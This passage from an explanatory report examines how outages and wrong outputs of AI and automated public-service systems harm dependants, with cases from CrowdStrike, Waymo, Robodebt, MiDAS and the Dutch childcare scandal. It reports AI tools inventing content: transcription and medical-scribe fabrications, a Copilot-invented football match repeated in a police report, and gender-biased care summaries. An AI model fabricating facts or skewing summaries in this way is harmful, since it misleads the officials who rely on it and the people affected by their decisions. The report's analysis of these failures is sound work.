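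The losses of the affected organisations can differ from the loss to the country. If a driver gave up waiting for a Land Rover and bought another British-built car, a rival gained part of what JLR lost, so the country lost less than JLR did. For public services, the total understates the harm, because much of the harm to the people who depend on them has no price and is left out.

Even if the £1.9 billion figure is accurate, it is less than 0.1% of what the British economy produces in a year. A loss of that size is hard to see in national statistics, but it was much easier to see among JLR's suppliers, where people lost their jobs.

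## When an AI system goes offline

When an AI system stops working, its users lose a service, much as they do when ransomware locks one. Staff switch to their fallback, work piles up, and the people who depend on them wait or go elsewhere. The ransomware pattern should fit this kind of AI failure better than it fits other kinds. But an AI outage usually has no attacker, so a large accidental outage is a useful first comparison.

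### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software monitors customers' computers for threats. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update containing a programming error, and Windows computers around the world crashed when they installed it. Nobody could apply the repair remotely, so IT staff had to go to each machine. The incident shows how an outage affects public services when nobody has broken in or stolen anything, though it wasn't mainly an AI failure.

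The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reports that some hospitals noticed little or nothing that day, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Some were affected indirectly because their local emergency call centres were down.

A research group in San Diego already had a system for detecting ransomware attacks on hospitals by checking whether the hospitals' computers answered over the internet. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used it to measure the outage. They sent signals to the hospitals' internet addresses every three hours. Every two and a half hours, they tried the connections that outside software uses to read patient records. They counted a hospital as disrupted if unusually few of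 its addresses answered or its records connection stopped answering.

They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They also counted 1,098 services that had failed and tried to find out what each one was for. Of these, 239 were used directly in patient care, such as systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies or opening patients' records. Another 169 helped to run the hospital, such as staff rotas. More than half either had little to do with patients, like donation pages, or could not be identified.

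Most of the disruption from the CrowdStrike update was short. The typical records connection was down for 5.1 hours. About 58% of the hospital services that the researchers timed recovered within six hours, and about 8% took more than 48. By contrast, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the outage, reports that when a cyber-attack forces hospitals onto their fallback procedures, they stay on them for an average of more than 24 days. After the CrowdStrike update, the cause was known and a repair was available the same day. The files on the crashed machines were intact, and IT staff did not have to find an intruder before restarting.

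These figures have limits. A system that didn't answer from outside may still have worked for staff inside the building. The hospitals were mostly customers of Epic, a large supplier of patient records software. The scans were also worse at detecting services that ran in the cloud or behind a firewall. Some of the 759 hospitals may also have had an unrelated fault that day. Unrelated faults can't explain much of the rise in failed records connections, from about six a day to 128. But Tully and colleagues give no comparison with other days for the address scans, which picked up most of the hospitals.

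The study also has no data on patients. We know roughly which hospitals lost which services and for how long, but not whether anyone died or became sicker as a result.

### Outages at AI companies

Public bodies and their software suppliers often use AI that runs on another company's computers, so they can lose the service even when their own systems are working. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had an outage of this kind on 23 November 2026. It lasted 1 hour 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic reported higher error rates on five named models and others at the same time. The problem affected its own apps and its API, which other organisations' software uses to reach Claude. A customer whose backup plan was to switch to another Claude model would probably have gained little.

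Such outages are fairly frequent but short. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* recorded 17 Claude incidents in the year to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes each and totalling about 14 hours, or 0.16% of the year. The site relies partly on complaints from users, so it may miss faults that few people noticed. Complaint counts also don't show who was affected or what they lost. When Claude failed worldwide on 24 August 2026, for example, Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* reported more than 1,300 complaints in the United States and 180 in India. A court whose transcription tool had stopped would probably have called its supplier instead of complaining on a public website.

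Engineers have studied these failures closely, but mainly to find out what causes them and how to fix them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) looked at incidents within Microsoft and found that the most common cause was the infrastructure that the models run on. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and day-to-day operation. It mentions only first-order harms to the company that provides the AI, namely lost revenue, extra customer support and damage to reputation.

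There seems to be no published account of an AI provider's outage harming a particular patient, litigant or benefit claimant. One likely reason is that few people come to harm when a note-writing tool is down for 49 minutes. A social worker can take notes by hand and type them up that evening. But hardly anyone is looking for such harm, either. Tully and colleagues know of no organisation that can track failures in American hospitals' computer systems as they happen, and AI tools are only a small part of those systems. The lack of recorded harm is therefore reassuring about short outages, but it is little evidence of what a long one would do.

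### How a backlog grows and clears

The length of an outage matters because each extra day can add several days of recovery. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 claims a day and can process 110 with its AI system but only 40 without it. Each day of outage adds 60 claims to the backlog. Once the system is back, the office can clear only 10 backlogged claims a day, so it needs six days to recover from each day of outage.

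More generally, if *a* claims arrive each day, the fallback can handle *f*, the restored system can handle *c*, and the outage lasts *T* days, then

backlog = (a − f) × T

days to clear it = (a − f) × T ÷ (c − a)

In this invented office, a one-hour outage in an eight-hour day leaves seven or eight claims waiting, and staff catch up within a day. An outage of three working weeks leaves 900 claims waiting, and catching up takes 90 working days, more than four months. If overtime raised the restored capacity from 110 claims a day to 130, catching up would take 30 working days. Spare capacity after an outage can therefore protect claimants as well as a better fallback can.

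The formula gives every claim the same weight, but staff can reduce the harm from a backlog of the same size by first handling claims from people with no other income.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A fallback can also fail because too many people or machines need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s account of a public hearing the following March.

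The AI in the cars was still working. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when a car is uncertain, it sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm what it should do. In a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025), Waymo said a "concentrated spike" in these requests had created a backlog and slowed its replies. The cars stood in the road while they waited for an answer.

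Waymo relied on remote workers as the fallback, and it had enough of them to help with an occasional puzzling junction but not with junctions across a third of a city. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote workers it had per car. Its emergency hotline was also overloaded, and in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It announced shortly after 7 p.m. that it had suspended the service, and its cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). People had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times.

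The most serious harm was to people who hadn't ordered a taxi. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, so the stalled cars could have prolonged the power cut, although SFCTA reports no sign that they did. It doesn't report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

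Most systems that fail only stop providing something. A stalled car also blocks the road, so everyone who needs to get past it depends on it too. Similarly, an AI system that controls a hospital's doors would obstruct anyone who needs to get through them if it failed. A list of the people who depend on a system should therefore include those it would obstruct if it stopped, as well as its users.

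Waymo said within days that it would change its software, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update gives the cars information about regional power cuts. The company also told the hearing that it had trained more of its hotline staff and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

### Switching off as a precaution

In November 2026 Waymo deliberately withdrew part of its service. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure on a Californian freeway, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated incursions into construction zones an imminent hazard (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Despite that headline, the order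 applied only to California, and Waymo chose to stop its freeway rides everywhere else.

The pause affected fewer places than some reports suggested. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. Rides on ordinary streets continued, so the main drawback for passengers was presumably a slower journey.

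Hospitals that shut down for fear of WannaCry suffered much the same harm as infected ones, but Waymo's precaution caused much less harm. The company could suspend only the part of the service that had gone wrong, and passengers had another route. It also chose when to suspend it, whereas in the power cut its cars stopped wherever they happened to be. Operators who want to switch off an AI system safely would benefit from building it so that staff can switch off one part at a time.

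A precautionary pause can last much longer than a technical fault. California's restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. This was the second halt to its freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If a regulator paused a benefits system on similar terms, the fallback might have to last for months.

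### Whether the AI advises or decides

An outage usually does less harm if the AI only advises. If a tool that summarises patients' records goes down, a nurse can still read the records, though it takes longer. If an AI system makes decisions that nobody else is ready to make, an outage may stop the work.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with an example of such a system. Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, works a shift she had asked not to work, because an AI system sets the rota and she can't find anyone on the staff with the power to override it. A hospital like Susan's could struggle to produce a rota if the system failed. CrowdStrike's faulty update did take down rota systems at some hospitals, though Tully and colleagues don't say whether any of them used AI.

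The harm from an outage also depends on how soon the system's next decision is needed. A system that sets a weekly rota could be down for an hour on most days without affecting anyone, because last week's decision still stands, but even a few minutes' outage has consequences when the system tells ambulances where to go.

An AI system that only advises can also be hard to do without. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a large Swedish trial in which AI support reduced radiologists' work in reading breast scans by 44%. If a screening programme then cut its radiology staff by the same proportion, those who remained would have about 1.8 times as much to read whenever the AI was down. There would be too few radiologists for the work, even though those who remained were as skilled as before.

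### How many organisations share a provider

When organisations share a provider, its outage is a common-cause failure, so a neighbouring organisation that has lost the same system can't take over the work.

Organisations may share an AI provider without knowing it. Two councils might buy note-writing tools from different companies that both use the same model through an API. Even if the models are different, they may run on the same cloud company's machines. Infrastructure was the most common cause of the failures in the Microsoft study, so a backup tool that runs on the same machines as the main one could fail with it. A council that wants a backup would need to ask both suppliers which model they use and where it runs.

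An advantage of sharing a provider is that a single repair can restore everyone. On 23 November, Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, and its customers didn't have to repair anything themselves. CrowdStrike's customers had to visit every crashed computer. A fault at an AI provider is therefore likely to affect many organisations at once, but for less time than a fault on their own machines. The danger is the rare outage that the provider can't fix quickly, because all its customers would then depend on their fallbacks at the same time.

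### Whether staff can still do the work

A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the task. The best-known evidence that AI might erode their skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After introducing the tool, the centres used it on some days and not on others. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.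 The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated without it. However, the rate at which the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests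 the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

The patients may have changed too. Those in the later group were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were under 60, but this may have missed some differences. In the later months, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the AI on, a lower share than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may partly be making up for a skill it has eroded, but the rate would also be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

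A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres because this didn't require laboratory results.

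| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in the same months | Without AI, after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once the AI is gone. Their results also can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five points. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,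 called it a reassuring signal.

The Polish study is more relevant for planning for outages, despite its weaknesses. An outage happens while staff are used to having the AI, as the Polish doctors were on their days without it. The Norwegian doctors had months to readjust, and a dip in the first few days could easily disappear in the average. But even the Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and nobody in either study suddenly lost it after relying on it every day.

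Budzyń and colleagues later described their own work as hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez treats the finding as an early signal, so it does not establish that AI has made doctors worse at their jobs. In a letter about the Polish study that shares its title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well staff perform with and without it. These precautions are easy enough to take without waiting for better evidence. A benefits office could do the same by having staff assess a few claims by hand each month, which would also show how many claims it could handle in an outage.

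### What carries over from ransomware

An outage delays patients' care in much the same way with or without an attacker. A surgeon who can't open a scan has to postpone the operation whether a criminal or a faulty update caused the outage. A harm graph of an AI outage can therefore include the same steps, from the failed system to the fallback, then to the backlog and the people waiting.

The harm spreads further along that path the longer an outage lasts, and AI outages have so far been very short. The American estimate of deaths after ransomware attacks shouldn't be applied to AI outages, because many of the attacked hospitals lost far more than one tool, and for much longer.

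The harm that ransomware does to IT staff only partly carries over to AI outages. After the CrowdStrike update, IT staff had the same kind of exhausting repair work as after an attack. But when an AI provider's own service fails, the provider's engineers do most of that work, and the customer's IT staff can do little but wait.

An ordinary AI outage doesn't cause the harms that begin with data theft. Nobody has copied the data, so nobody can publish it or blackmail patients with it, and the hospital doesn't have to spend a year finding out whose records were taken. There is also no ransom to consider and no intruder to remove before restarting. If criminals attacked the AI provider itself, all of these problems would arise, possibly for many of its customers at once.

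A hospital that has practised for ransomware has already practised for most of what an AI outage would involve. It most needs to check any plan to send patients or samples to a neighbouring hospital, because that hospital may use the same AI and lose it at the same time.

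## When an automated system keeps running and is wrong

When a benefits office's computers go down, the staff and everyone in the queue know it. If the computers are working but wrongly flag a claimant as having lied about her income, the office carries on as usual. The false finding goes into her file, and an official or another program stops her payments. The tax office may then keep her refund to cover a debt she doesn't owe. She may be the only person who knows that anything is wrong, and people are less likely to believe her because she has been accused of lying.

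The best-known failures of this kind happened in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. They are good evidence of how a wrong result reaches and affects people, but weaker evidence about AI, because only the Dutch system learned from examples, and only some of the harm in the Netherlands began with that system.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting a $47 million computer system called MiDAS decide on its own whether claimants had committed fraud, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The system also reviewed six years of old claims and accused some people over benefits from as long ago as 2007.

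The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained in its reply to an audit that MiDAS could send a questionnaire to resolve a conflict it found in a claimant's records. In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, former claimants alleged that the questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer checked, and that MiDAS treated a missing answer as fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

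Conflicting records led to a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't answer it, the system automatically found that she had committed fraud. That finding led to a penalty, and then to the seizure of her property. All of this could happen without any official having looked at her case.

According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and 93% of the computer-only decisions that the state reviewed were wrong. The state reviewed more than 20,000 of these decisions, then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the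 staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

Some of the fault was technical. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a data-import failure that often led MiDAS to accuse people based on incomplete information. But in 72% of the staff-assisted cases that the agency overturned, it had averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. Averaging, whether done by software or by hand, makes someone who earned all her wages in January and claimed benefits in March look as though she was also working in March.

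The agency also chose to let the system issue accusations without review. It was short of money when it bought the system; in 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that the state had passed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS started. These choices would have made life harder for unemployed people even if the software had worked perfectly.

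People outside the agency exposed the fault. One of them, Steve Gray, represented claimants, and the governor later appointed him to run the agency. The agency had stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a court agreement that made the change binding. People whose property the state had seized without due process waited nearly nine years before the Michigan Attorney General announced a $20 million settlement for them.

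### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a similar shortcut to look for overpaid benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, took each person's annual income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Robodebt divides A$26,000 by 26, counts her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and calculates a debt for the whole time she was on benefits. To disprove it, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

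The Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. It twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led a class action, for a debt of more than A$14,000 (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement, he said that vulnerable people had suffered financial hardship and distress, and that some had taken their own lives (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021).

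Officials had averaged incomes before automation, but a person usually checked the result before the department asked anyone for money. Automation removed most of that checking, and the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The main fault was legal, however. The software did what its designers intended throughout, and officials had received warnings about the legal problem. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, according to the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it continued the scheme and conceded the point only in November 2019, when a recipient took it to the Federal Court.

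The class action ended in a 2021 settlement worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunded or cancelled debt. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that claimants received about A$112 million in payments in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered information not considered in the 2021 settlement, as SBS News reports, and the claimants' lawyers appealed.

On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, with further money for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), anyone who failed to register by 6 March 2026 would get nothing, so many of the people the scheme accused will be excluded. The lawyers expect to start paying before the end of 2026, according to the Australian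 Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes two serious faults: the model considered whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and it gave officials no explanation for a high score.

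The system used machine learning, but the model didn't select all of the parents who suffered. In one of the cases that exposed the scandal, a team of officials suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of parents who used it. The officials chose these families without using a score. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of them.

However a parent came under suspicion, if she couldn't prove that she had paid a minor part of her own childcare costs, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. The chain of harm ran from a high risk score, or a suspicion about the agency, to an official's check, a missing document, a demand for a whole year's benefit, and finally a debt that the family couldn't pay.

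A lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, two newspaper and television journalists, and two members of parliament kept asking questions until the scale of the problem became clear. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament itself and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for redress. Each parent recognised as a victim had received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. If every applicant had received the average, the bill would have been about €2.8 billion. But in March 2026 the government put the expected cost of the whole operation at up to €11.6 billion. Judging by the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report (2026), the rest includes compensation for further losses, support from local councils, and separate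 schemes for children, former partners and surviving relatives.

The Dutch cabinet hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. According to the government, another 286 parents asked for compensation for further losses between April and June 2026.

### How much of this was the computer's fault

| | How it chose people | What the system contributed | What policy and officials contributed |
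|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Missing data, automatic accusations | Averaged wages, heavy penalties, no review |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Far more debts than staff could have raised | An unlawful method, ignored warnings |
| Dutch benefits | A learned model for some parents, officials for others | Unexplained and discriminatory risk scores | Repayment of a whole year's benefit for a small gap |

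More accurate software would have helped most in Michigan, where data were missing. It would have made little difference in Australia, because an average was an unlawful basis for a debt even if the software calculated it correctly. Even if the Dutch model had correctly identified every parent with missing paperwork, those parents would still have owed a year's benefit.

Among these cases, only the Dutch one provides direct evidence about learned systems. It shows that an official may act on a score without knowing the reason for it. But the steps after a wrong result don't depend on how the computer reached it, so a false accusation from an AI system would lead to the same penalty and the same seized tax refund. It is still unclear how often current AI produces wrong results that lead to harm like this.

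### Errors in AI-written notes

Tests have found many errors in the AI tools that turn speech into notes. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), an influential early study, ran thousands of short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as references to violence. Inventions were slightly more common for people with aphasia, a condition that affects speech. The software has changed since then, so these rates describe older versions, but the study showed that transcripts can contain errors that mishearing doesn't explain.

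Newer tools also summarise, which gives them more room for error. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI "scribes", which listen to a medical appointment and write the doctor's note. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine made up information and suggested treatment that the conversation hadn't mentioned, such as blood tests. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

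The Ontario tests used two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), so no real patient received the wrong drug. They showed that most of the AI notetakers could get a prescription wrong, but two conversations are far too few to estimate how often they would. Doctors objected that the tests took place in 2024 and that a doctor is supposed to check the note. The second objection is reasonable as long as doctors do check, but they become less likely to check as they come to trust the tool.

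In social work, errors have got into real files. The reports of false suicide warnings in care records come from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company that advises on social care law. A false warning in a file is closer to harm than a false sentence in a laboratory test, because the next social worker may act on it. But interviews with staff can't measure how often this happens, and they are a poor way to find people who received the wrong care as a result.

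Social workers are supposed to catch the tools' errors. They take full responsibility for what the tools write, but Parker's institute found that they differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Those who trust the tools more will presumably read the notes less carefully. The institute also called councils' evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. If councils hardly look for errors, the small number of known cases is weak evidence that errors are rare.

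Bias is harder to find than a made-up sentence because each note may look sensible on its own. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real care notes on 617 older people, changed only the person's gender, and had AI models summarise both versions. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), he reports that Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and seriously than women's. One summary described a man as having a "complex medical history" and poor mobility, while the summary of the same notes with the gender changed described a woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women.

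If a council used a model like Gemma to decide how much help people needed, women could get less care than men with identical needs. Rickman's study doesn't show that this has happened, since the summaries were an experiment and nobody's care depended on them. Complaints are unlikely to reveal such a fault, because a woman who reads that she is independent can't see what the model would have written about a man with the same needs.

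### A football match that never took place

The best-documented public-service failure involving AI in 2026 concerns a police force's advice about football fans. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city council's safety advisory group decided that the visiting fans should not attend. It relied mainly on West Midlands Police, who had described serious disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

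On 24 October the police gave the advisory group a written report for its review of the decision. In it, the police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023. That match never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the claim in response to a search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Home Affairs Committee. The committee also saw confidential evidence that some of the force's main claims about Amsterdam had come from Copilot. Senior officers repeated false claims to the advisory group and then to the MPs.

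The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. But on 10 October a commander had already sent the group's chair a letter about Amsterdam that contained questionable information, some of it from an AI search. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the police didn't repeat the letter's errors when they spoke to the group on 16 October, although the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

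Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traced one of them, the West Ham match, to Copilot. Others were exaggerations or mix-ups that people can easily make without AI. For example, the report accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that it was a Maccabi fan who had ended up in a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had played a part, with officers giving too much weight to claims that fitted what they already believed.

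AI's share of the harm therefore looks small, and the ban would probably have gone ahead without it. The advisory group could have checked the police account of Amsterdam against the public record, but it accepted that account. The fans missed a match, and many Jewish residents of Birmingham told the committee that they felt badly let down. Most of that harm came from the ban itself and from the failure to consult them.

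The error persisted despite several chances to catch it. *The Sunday Times* reported in November that Dutch police disputed the force's account. On 1 December, the chief constable told MPs that the West Ham match had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January, he told them that it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that he hadn't known, but found that others in the force had known by then.

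In August 2026 the police complaints body, the IOPC, said it was investigating five people, including the former chief constable. One of them, a staff member, allegedly took wrong information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has made no findings yet.

### A false match that put a woman in jail

The harm is much clearer in the case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud after face-recognition software, a form of machine learning, matched her to surveillance footage.

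The match came from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had bought their own face-recognition system and shared the result with Fargo police at Fargo's request. West Fargo police told MPR News (2026) that they didn't seek charges over the incident in their own city because they lacked the evidence to charge anyone. But Fargo police obtained a warrant, so a possible match became grounds for an arrest after passing from one force to another, though nothing had made it more likely to be right.

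Lipps spent more than five months in custody. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her lawyer eventually asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud in Fargo. She got out on Christmas Eve with no money to travel home. Her bills went unpaid while she was in jail, and she lost her house, her car and her dog.

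The software made the false match, but people kept Angela Lipps in jail. According to O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*, they held her without bail, and nobody in authority had looked at the bank records that cleared her. The Fargo and West Fargo police each had a reason to think the other was responsible. In KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, a West Fargo police representative says that agencies receiving a match have to decide for themselves whether to bring charges. Fargo's police chief told KFGO (2026) that he had found no malicious conduct, but perhaps "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight.

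Fargo's detectives may no longer use another local force's face-recognition system. They must go through a state or federal body, and a commander must approve each search, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). These rules should reduce careless searches, but they wouldn't by themselves make anyone check whether the suspect was in another state.

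ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists similar cases across the United States. The list shows that false matches can lead to wrongful arrests, but it gives no error rate because nobody knows how many searches police make or how many wrongly arrested people never learn why they were arrested.

### Who loses first, and who pays later

In a ransomware attack, the operator is usually the first to suffer. Hackney Council lost its systems before Miss B lost any benefit. When a system keeps running and is wrong, the people who depend on it can suffer for months or years while the operator is unharmed. The operator may even gain financially when it wrongly stops a benefit or wrongly collects a debt.

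A recent British case has unusually good figures, although the system was ordinary data matching, with no sign of AI. In August 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began using airline data to find parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. The data recorded booked journeys, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have emigrated. A family could also appear to have emigrated if they flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland.

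HMRC knew about such problems. In a pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence that the parent still had a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the cases. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC then had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments straight away. Some parents received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

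The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the claims were ineligible. Another 59%, about 14,000 cases, were either eligible or dropped out once HMRC had checked for employment. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, reporters there and at the Guardian exposed the errors. HMRC changed its procedures within weeks, and by the end of December it had settled 93% of the cases in which parents proved to be eligible.

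HMRC put its savings from these enquiries at £60 million, which includes legitimate savings from stopping payments to people who had left the country. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC also had to answer more than 22,500 phone calls, but eligible parents bore most of the harm from the errors and were affected first.

Where operators did pay heavily, the bill came years later.

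| Operator | When harm to dependants began | What the operator paid, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's unemployment agency | 2013 | $20 million, after nearly nine years |
| Australian government | 2015 | About A$112 million in 2022, with A$475 million more approved in 2026 |
| Dutch tax authority | By 2014 | Up to €11.6 billion for the whole operation, which is due to end in 2027 |
| Detroit police | 2020 | $300,000 in 2024 |

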